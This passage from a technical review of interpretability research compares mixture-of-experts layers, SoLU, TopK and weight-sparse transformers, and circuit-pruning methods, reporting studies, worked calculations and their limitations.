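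Explanations based on readable neurons in the routed experts may also miss much of the computation. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced Gemma 4's predictions on 23 short prompts, the shared expert had about half or more of the estimated influence in most layers. They also inspected a few circuits in other MoE models by hand, and the shared neurons seemed largely polysemantic. Among the routed experts, one or two usually had most of the influence, and the important neurons in the dominant expert tended to have similar themes. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the model may represent a feature as a combination of a few neurons within one expert, which would leave each neuron polysemantic.

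### Why transcoders are a poor fit

A transcoder could in principle separate such combinations, but an MoE layer has so many neurons that a transcoder of the usual size would have few or no features left after copying them. The layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. A typical wide transcoder has 262,144 features. If it learned perfectly, it could use all of them to copy neurons and would add nothing new.

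In practice, the transcoder copied only some of the layer's neurons. With random initialization, 15.8% of its features matched a neuron, and together they covered only 25.6% of the layer's neurons. Starting the encoder from the neurons' own input directions raised these figures to 30.7% and 44.0%. The difficulty also occurred with a dense model, Gemma 3 4B. A gated MLP trained to imitate one of its layers, with the same form and width, recovered only 73% of the original neurons.

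Their rule of at least four features per neuron would require more than 526,000 features for this one Qwen3.5 layer. They therefore advise against using transcoders on MoE models at all, although they trained transcoders on only one layer of one such model. The advice doesn't extend to every learned dictionary, since Lasy and colleagues got their best descriptions of the router's choices from SAE features.

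## Layers that let only a few neurons fire

Herbst and colleagues found that one neuron in a standard expert can often detect a concept well, but an active expert may still use most of its neurons on the same token. Other designs limit the number of active neurons directly. A layer with only a few strongly active neurons should have less opportunity to spread a feature over many neurons.

### SoLU

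Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the activation function of an ordinary MLP. The usual function, GELU, scales each entry by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that entry alone. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) uses a softmax over the whole layer instead:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Increasing one entry therefore shrinks the outputs of the others. For example, the vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the two large entries keep almost half their value and the small ones nearly disappear.

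SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of SoLU's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, models of 1 to 64 layers performed as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

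The normalisation also undoes part of what SoLU does. Both inputs below have a length of 4, but the first is concentrated in one neuron and the second is spread over two:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (2.83, 2.83, 0, 0) | (1.34, 1.34, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out vector to half the length of the other, and normalisation then gives both a length of 2. Normalisation also cancels the softmax denominator, because dividing every entry by the same number does not change the normalised result. The model would therefore make the same predictions with $x \odot \exp(x)$. The denominator changes only the numbers an analyst reads before normalisation.

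Three annotators from the research team judged 60 SoLU neurons and 60 ordinary ones at each of five model sizes, without knowing which were which. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, a difference that could be due to chance with so few neurons. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so part of the improvement may not come from SoLU.

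Elhage and colleagues then looked for features hidden in the weak activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but it fits their suspicion that the normalisation lets the model "smuggle" features past SoLU. Features aligned with a neuron dominate when they are present. When no such feature is present, the normalisation amplifies other features, and an analyst who reads only the SoLU activations could easily miss them.

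The researchers later added a note saying that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. The annotators saw only strong activations, and a layer's design can make those look consistent without making the neuron monosemantic.

### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

The *Sparse Transformer* of Korznikov and colleagues, the model with known neurons described earlier, sets weak activations to exactly zero. A later normalisation then has nothing to amplify. Each MLP computes

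$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

The model has five layers, eight attention heads and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They combined each of seven widths, from 1 to 64 times the residual stream's, with each of five settings for $K$ (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). All 35 used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

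For their main model they chose a width of 32 and a $K$ of 8, which leaves about 0.1% of a layer's 8,192 neurons active on each token. They compared it with dense models on the AutoInterp test worked through earlier, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Model | AutoInterp | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 1 | 0.565 | 0.065 |
| Dense, width 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.105 |
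| Dense, width 32 (same width) | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Sparse, width 32, $K$ = 8 | 0.866 | 0.366 |

The sparse neurons' advantage over guessing is 3.5 times that of the loss-matched model and 2.2 times that of the width-matched one. These gaps are much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Width alone helps a little, and sparsity adds much more. But the comparison didn't include a narrow sparse model, so sparsity may work this well only in a wide layer. That could explain why this result differs from the failed attempts that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023.

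The dense neurons also kept all their weak activations. In the SAEBench comparison described earlier, discarding weak activations closed most of the gap between ordinary neurons and SAE features. Some of the sparse model's advantage may therefore come from removing weak activations, which an analyst could also do in a dense model without retraining it.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons at several activation strengths and could name a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises and a third to the moral at the end of a story. The labels fit less well at low strengths. For example, one neuron responds to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow", but at a tenth of its peak activation it also fires on the last word of "Lily didn't like it".

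### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that preserves it. They calculated faithfulness and completeness as shares of the original probability, setting ablated neurons to zero. Zero is a more natural replacement value here than in a dense model because each neuron is at zero on nearly every token.

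Eleven neurons gave a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Some in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent the character and his hunger, and those in the last three layers promote verbs and then "eat" in particular. Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect on the prediction.

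They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, all with a predicted word that had a probability of at least 0.8. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. Some of these circuits are much less complete than others:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| "eat" | 11 | 20% |
| "better" | 10 | 4% |
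| "door" | 49 | 2% |
| "mirror" | 3 | 91% |

Three neurons can produce "mirror" on their own, but the model barely needs them, so it must have other routes to the same word.

These circuits are not comparable with the 200 or so neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, because each explains one prediction on one prompt, while the Llama circuit had to work on many sentences. Korznikov and colleagues report no circuits for their dense models, so it is unclear how much of these circuits' small size comes from sparsity and how much from the simple text.

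### The price in width

Limiting the active neurons makes the model predict text less well, and widening its layers compensates. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss of all 35 models with

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width relative to the residual stream. To find the cost of cutting $K$ from 64 to 8, set the two losses equal:

$$M_1^{-0.038}\cdot 64^{-0.015} = M_2^{-0.038}\cdot 8^{-0.015}
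\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\frac{M_2}{M_1} = 8^{\,0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

Offsetting an eightfold cut in active neurons therefore takes about 2.3 times the width. This factor ranges from 1.9 to 3.0 when the exponents are taken at opposite ends of their confidence intervals. The law is also only approximate for individual models. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half of the 0.044 rise in loss that the law predicts when $K$ drops from 64 to 8 at this width.

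The figure of 2.3 is relative to a model that is already sparse. The main model needs eight times the width of the dense model with equal loss. It must also compute all 8,192 activations to find the top eight, which takes about four times as many multiplications as the whole dense MLP.

Extra width stops helping when the added neurons never fire. Korznikov and colleagues reset silent neurons every 1,000 training steps, but with a $K$ of 8, a width of 64 still left 22.9% of neurons dead, compared with 3.5% at a width of 32.

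### What happens when a dense layer imitates a sparse one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test the idea that polysemantic neurons come from compressing many features into too few units. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the model's third MLP layer, which has 8,192, and it reproduced the layer's output with a normalised error of 0.078.

When the dense neurons' activations were averaged over the tokens where a given sparse neuron fired, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons were needed to account for 80% of a typical dense neuron's total. One dense neuron combined four main patterns: body parts after "own"; verbs after "they"; the words "again" or "in" after "together"; and expressions of time after "upon".

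The figure of 150 may be too high. Eight sparse neurons fire on each token, so a dense neuron that copied just one of them would still appear linked to the others that often fire with it. Korznikov and colleagues checked the weights more directly by mixing the sparse neurons' weight vectors in the measured proportions and comparing each mixture with the dense neuron's real weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled proportions. This is good evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, although the dense layer learned by imitation, whereas an ordinary one learns by predicting text.

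### Choosing among linear neurons

The TopK layer computes every activation and then discards nearly all of them. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, avoids this by choosing the neurons first. The layer treats each neuron as an expert, a gate selects a few, and the selected neurons have no nonlinearity of their own:

$$y = \sum_{i\ \text{selected}} g_i\,\big(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x\big)\,w^{\text{out}}_i$$

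The gate arranges the neurons in a grid and computes one score per row and one per column, so it needs only 2,048 scores to choose among about a million neurons. Each layer runs several of these selections in parallel and keeps eight neurons from each. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the MLP parameters are active on a token.

Once the gating weights $g_i$ are fixed, the layer is a single matrix, which an analyst can study with ordinary linear algebra. The full layer is still nonlinear because $g_i$ depends on $x$. For example, doubling $x$ doubles both $g_i$ and $w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x$, so the output quadruples. A selected neuron subtracts its output vector when $w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x$ is negative, so an analyst may need to label the two signs separately, as with gated MLPs.

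Schug compared the design with two dense MPLs, a standard mixture-of-experts layer and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts. Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, giving every design the same four compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The expert designs predicted text better than the dense ones for the same compute, and Schug reports that the new layer improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) across the budgets. At the largest budget, adding a nonlinearity raised perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6 with Swish and 21.1 with ReLU. These comparisons match the number of operations but not the training time, and current hardware runs dense layers much more efficiently.

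The evidence on readability comes from a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug recorded the gating weights at each token and looked for tokens with similar weights. The closest matches for "dog" included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and those for the name "Max" were mostly other names. Even the closest matches for "wore" were distant and unrelated. The test shows that the gate often uses similar groups of neurons for similar words, but not whether any single neuron has a clear meaning.

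In the factual-recall test, the model completed prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories usually continue with "slow". Schug kept the prompt but replaced its gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun, so different neurons processed the original activations. He measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other noun's adjective, where 0 means no change and 1 means the full difference between the two prompts. The effect was moderate. It was larger when he replaced the weights at the noun than at "was", and larger in all layers together than in any single one. The choice of neurons therefore helps retrieve the fact, mostly when the noun appears, but other parts of the model probably also store some of it.

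### Monet

Monet takes small experts further in number but not in size. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, give each layer 262,144 experts, which they assemble from two sets of 512 halves. In the horizontal version, expert $(i,j)$ combines input half $i$ with output half $j$:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

A router chooses input halves and output halves separately, so it activates every pairing of a chosen input half with a chosen output half. If it chooses input halves 2 and 5 and output halves 1 and 7, it activates experts (2, 1), (2, 7), (5, 1) and (5, 7). Several routers work in parallel to allow more varied selections. The vertical version splits each expert into a left and a right half.

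The expert count makes the layer sound larger than it is. According to an online explainer, also titled *Monet*, the input halves together contain exactly as many neurons as an ordinary MLP. The model with 1.4 billion parameters has 512 input halves of 16 neurons each, or 8,192 neurons in total. The 512 experts that share an input half therefore use the same neurons and differ only in when the router selects them and what they output. The layer also runs all the halves on every token before zeroing most of the results, so it uses at least as much computation as an ordinary MLP, even though engineers usually choose experts to save computation.

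Park and colleagues trained models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On eight standard benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt, the vertical version scored an average of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower than ordinary models of similar size, and the horizontal version scored 1.7 to 2.1 points lower.

Their best evidence that experts specialise comes from removing them. In a model trained on code, they deleted the experts that the router used mainly for Python. The share of Python problems that the model could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 points, compared with an average of 1.1 points for five other programming languages. When they targeted other languages in the same way, the drop in the target language ranged from 9.1 points for JavaScript to 26.6 for PHP. They also removed the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text. On prompts likely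 to lead to toxic text, the probability of producing any fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and benchmark performance did not change.

These results do not establish that individual experts are monosemantic, because a group of experts can be specific to Python even if each one does several unrelated things in Python. Park and colleagues show individual experts for US states and Bayesian statistics, among others, but acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of how many experts are this clear.

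### MoE-X

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, keep a small number of large experts but try to make few neurons fire inside them. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in the experts and a router that prefers those likely to have the fewest active neurons. Computing every activation to find out would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number. It treats each expert's input weights as draws from a normal distribution, which gives the values before the ReLU a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. With $D$ neurons, the expected number above zero is

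$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of 0 predicts 1,024 active neurons and a ratio of −1 predicts 325, so the router would choose the second. The router's scores tracked the real sparsity closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95.

Yang and colleagues tested several designs on chess games written as text, because the units can be checked against the known state of the board. Their coverage metric is the average F1 score across board properties, using the unit that best detects each one. Their reconstruction metric measures how well the board can be recovered from the units together.

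| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU, PEER and both versions of Monet scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet scores poorly because its experts share halves and cannot act independently, and they call for re-evaluating designs presented as more interpretable. The test counts only readable units that relate to the board, so the low scores do not refute the human ratings for SoLU. They do show that SoLU's advantage depends on how interpretability is measured.

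Most of MoE-X's advantage in coverage comes from routing in general, since a standard mixture of experts almost matches it. Both designs have 16,384 neurons per layer, of which 4,096 belong to the two experts in use. The dense model has only 4,096 in total. A larger pool tends to score higher on coverage, which is based on the best unit for each property. But size alone is not enough, since PEER also has a large pool of tiny experts and scored lower.

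Nearly all of the improvement in reconstruction came from the ReLU, which raised the standard design's score from 0.734 to 0.829. The special router added only another 0.011.

On ordinary text, the small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4, which was worse than a standard mixture of experts (18.4) but better than GPT-2 Small (22.8). However, it used 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 Small. In a detection test on 1,000 random units, its labels were about as accurate as those of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. The medium MoE-X model did better than that SAE, but it was also much larger.

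### Small models and dense attention

SoLU is the only one of these designs tested at 50 billion parameters, and its benefit nearly disappeared at that size. The TopK transformer and Schug's readability study used tiny models and children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their model's neurons represent simple things, such as sentence patterns and characters' states, and that the model is too small for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

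All of these designs also leave attention dense. In the "eat" circuit, attention has to carry the information about Jack's hunger to the end of the sentence, and the search for neurons left every attention head intact. The 11 neurons therefore explain only the MLPs' part in the prediction.

### Whether the mixing moves elsewhere

Forcing sparsity might also push superposition from single neurons into combinations of them. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a proposal for models made of many tiny experts, gives an example with two units:

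| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Dog |
| 0 | 10 | Cat |
| 10 | 10 | Bird |

Each unit looks almost monosemantic, but the pair represents three animals. Training a model to predict text favors such codes, because they let it store more with the same number of active units. Eight neurons out of 8,192 can form about $5 \times 10^{26}$ different sets, so there is plenty of room for these codes. The commenter suggests training the sparse model to imitate a fixed target, such as a larger model's predictions, instead of minimizing its own loss.

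The proposal includes a planned check of whether pairs of units fire together more often than their separate rates predict. That check alone could not settle the question, because real concepts also occur together, as hunger and food do. Scoring each label only on tokens where a particular partner is also active would be more informative. In the example, the label "dog" would be right whenever unit 1 fires alone and wrong whenever unit 2 fires with it. The TopK transformer's high AutoInterp score makes very common codes of this kind less likely, but that test averages over all of a neuron's partners and could miss codes that involve only a few.

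## Transformers with mostly zero weights

The TopK transformer limits how many neurons fire, but each active neuron still reads from and writes to all 256 coordinates of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by a team at OpenAI in November 2025, describes models with most of these connections removed. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which the paper calls channels.

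The zeros also give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees would turn a row of weights such as (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) and exceed the limit on nonzero weights. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single channel represents.

### Training with fewer and fewer weights

The models resemble GPT-2, typically with eight layers and 2,048 channels, and learn to predict Python code. Each training step has three parts:

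1. Update every weight with AdamW, a standard optimiser.
2. In each matrix, keep a fixed fraction of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower that fraction slightly for the next step.

The fraction of nonzero weights starts at 1 and reaches its target halfway through training, or after 80% of training for the largest and sparsest models. A weight at zero still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Lowering the fraction gradually helped only when the team also scaled up the learning rate as the number of nonzero weights fell. To reduce the number of dead neurons, they left each neuron at least four nonzero weights.

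The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations, by absolute value, at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. This is a much weaker limit than keeping eight neurons out of 8,192. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between skill and circuit size, but too much made it worse. A small dense table adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

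### Finding a circuit with a learned mask

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node is one MLP neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

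Each node $i$ has a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the circuit includes the node and 0 otherwise. Nodes outside the circuit keep their average activation over the training text, $\bar{x}_i$. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $x_i$ is the node's normal activation and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the one that the rest of the model receives. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method learns a number $\tau_i$ for each node and includes the node if $\tau_i$ is positive. In the backward pass it uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the switch. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token.

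A final search finds the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The team tuned the pruning settings separately for each model and task, using 256 runs for each pair. They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final token scores, but say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

Measured by number of edges, circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models of similar loss, as noted earlier, and this holds at any given task loss. Counting edges favours sparse models, which could explain part of the difference, because every node on one side of a dense matrix shares an edge with every node on the other, however weak. Ablating only the nodes in the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

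Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller, because a wider model has more places to put those weights and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full. In this task, the string starts with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to end it with the matching quote. The circuit works in two steps:

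1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both opening tokens and so detects a quote. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends mainly to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. There it raises the score of the matching closing quote.

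Suppose the text has five tokens and the head's score is 4 at the opening quote and 0 at the other four. The softmax gives the quote an attention weight of $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or 0.93. If the type is encoded as +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.93 or −0.93.

The team checked that the query is nearly constant. Replacing it with a constant on all kinds of code raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147.

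The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other kinds of code. Only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across all the training text.

### The bracket counter and the mistakes it predicts

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with `]` or `]]`. An attention head in layer 2 reads a channel that is active on every open bracket. Its queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and writes the channel's average, which the circuit uses as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then promotes `]]` only if this average is above a threshold.

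An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. The circuit should therefore make predictable mistakes, as these made-up numbers with a threshold of 0.15 show:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
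| Flat list after a comment containing an open bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

The full, unpruned model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar skill also failed on long lists. This is the best evidence for any of the circuits, because the circuit correctly predicted how the full model would behave on new kinds of input.

The description is still simplified. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. The team also removed a layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal and rescaled the signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if an analyst uses it freely.

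A label for when a node fires may not be enough, because how strongly it fires can also matter. The depth channel, for example, has different strengths outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. When the team replaced every node in their circuits with a two-level switch, the circuits could still do many of the tasks, but not all. The replacement generally did less harm in models with more nonzero weights, although their circuits were larger.

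A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The team calls this account partial. They chose all three circuits because these seemed simple, and they spent about a day on each, so the examples do not show how readable a typical circuit is.

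### Bridges to an existing dense model

A circuit in a specially trained model doesn't directly explain any model that people use. The OpenAI team therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's residual channels.

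The sparse model and the bridges have two training goals besides predicting text. The bridges' translations should match the other model's real activations, and the final predictions should match the dense model's when the computation starts in one model and switches to the other at some layer. Covering every mixture of sparse and dense layers would be ideal, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer, so training only uses those with a single switch.

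They tested the bridges by editing a single channel. In a sparse model with four layers, they changed the quote-type channel from its value for a double quote to its value for a single quote, then used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A second edit made the dense model treat `return True` more like `while True`, which raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply.

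The team calls these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand. The edits show that the channels correspond to useful directions in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes its answers with the same circuit.

### A replication and four problems with pruning

In February 2026, an independent replication tested the method on small models trained on simple English stories. The first task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, the second used sentences with two people, and the third was to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. The sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the advantage does not come only from having fewer connections.

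The same work found four signs that the circuits may not show what the full model does.

Most strikingly, pruning also solved a nonsense task in which the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when Rita was tired, when". A circuit of about 30 nodes chose the right word more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for similar performance on the real pronoun task. Choosing a few nodes out of thousands is a kind of training, and it can apparently produce a behaviour that the full model has no reason to have.

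Pruning can also remove important attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. It still works because its value nodes are active almost only on names.

Pruning can also change what a node represents. One node separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict which kind it is.

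Different pruning runs can find circuits that follow different rules. In the second task, the model might read "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and have to choose "him", which refers to Leo. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. In one model, 77 of 100 pruning runs reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were nearly always wrong on such prompts, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

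### Faults of the method and faults of the models

These problems are mainly evidence against the pruning method. It optimizes only for low task loss and few nodes, so it can select any set of nodes that does the task, whether or not the full model uses them that way. The replication also set ablated nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

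The bracket counter is less open to this criticism because it predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. The 16-fold comparison is more vulnerable because it depends on pruning both models and is fair only if the search goes wrong to a similar extent in each.

There is evidence from image models that this may not be the case. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer and compared its circuits for 100 kinds of image with those of the original. Zhang changed the search in three ways:

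- The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels.
- The divisors in the normalisation steps could not fall below their original values, so that normalisation could not amplify a small circuit.
- All circuits in a comparison had to match their own model's decisions equally well.

The circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the sparser ones. The sparser models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because those models had fewer weights everywhere. Without the limit on the divisors, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than the 90%-sparse models' circuits, which made the sparse circuits look smaller than they were. In the February replication, keeping the divisors at their original values also led to much larger circuits.

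Zhang's result is compatible with OpenAI's because the image models became sparse only after ordinary training. Zhang suggests that a model may organise its computation around sparse weights if it trains with them, while pruning after training only removes connections from a computation that is already tangled. Testing this would require training the same model with sparse weights from scratch and comparing circuits using the corrected search.

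### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to start from the weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short rule can predict where a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing those tokens to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One of these functions returns true when the current token is `import` or `from`.

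To test a rule $f$, they kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule was true, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule is true. The "inverse" is the same measure with the weight restored only where the rule is false.

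Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only on tokens where the rule is true leaves an increase of 0.00004, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.00036, so the inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true on no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules that score well because they are true on almost every token.

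| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero MLP weights sampled in each model. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35%, which is consistent with the first column.

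The two models from the replication make the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse model's lead grows under the stricter test, partly because removing a single weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, so that weight's score is mostly noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the stricter test.

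Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Allowing richer rules could also raise the rates. For one weight in the quote circuit, the best rule based on only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quote mark can open or close a string. A rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83.

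Single weights can show details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the sparse story model fires on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Among its strongest input weights, six respond to verbs of speech, while three respond to words such as "thought" and "believed" and lower its activation. But these rules only describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation, which the circuit diagrams are meant to show.

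### Cost and later attempts to scale

According to the OpenAI team, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as similarly capable dense models, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second this way, compared with about 60 trillion for other work. Skipping scattered zeros is only worthwhile when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. Even then, it speeds up training only a little, because training starts with dense weights and computes gradients for all of them.

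The team could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. In a post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao wrote that developers are unlikely ever to train frontier models with mostly zero weights. He hopes for a fully interpretable model with about the ability of GPT-3. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either making the training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from dense models.

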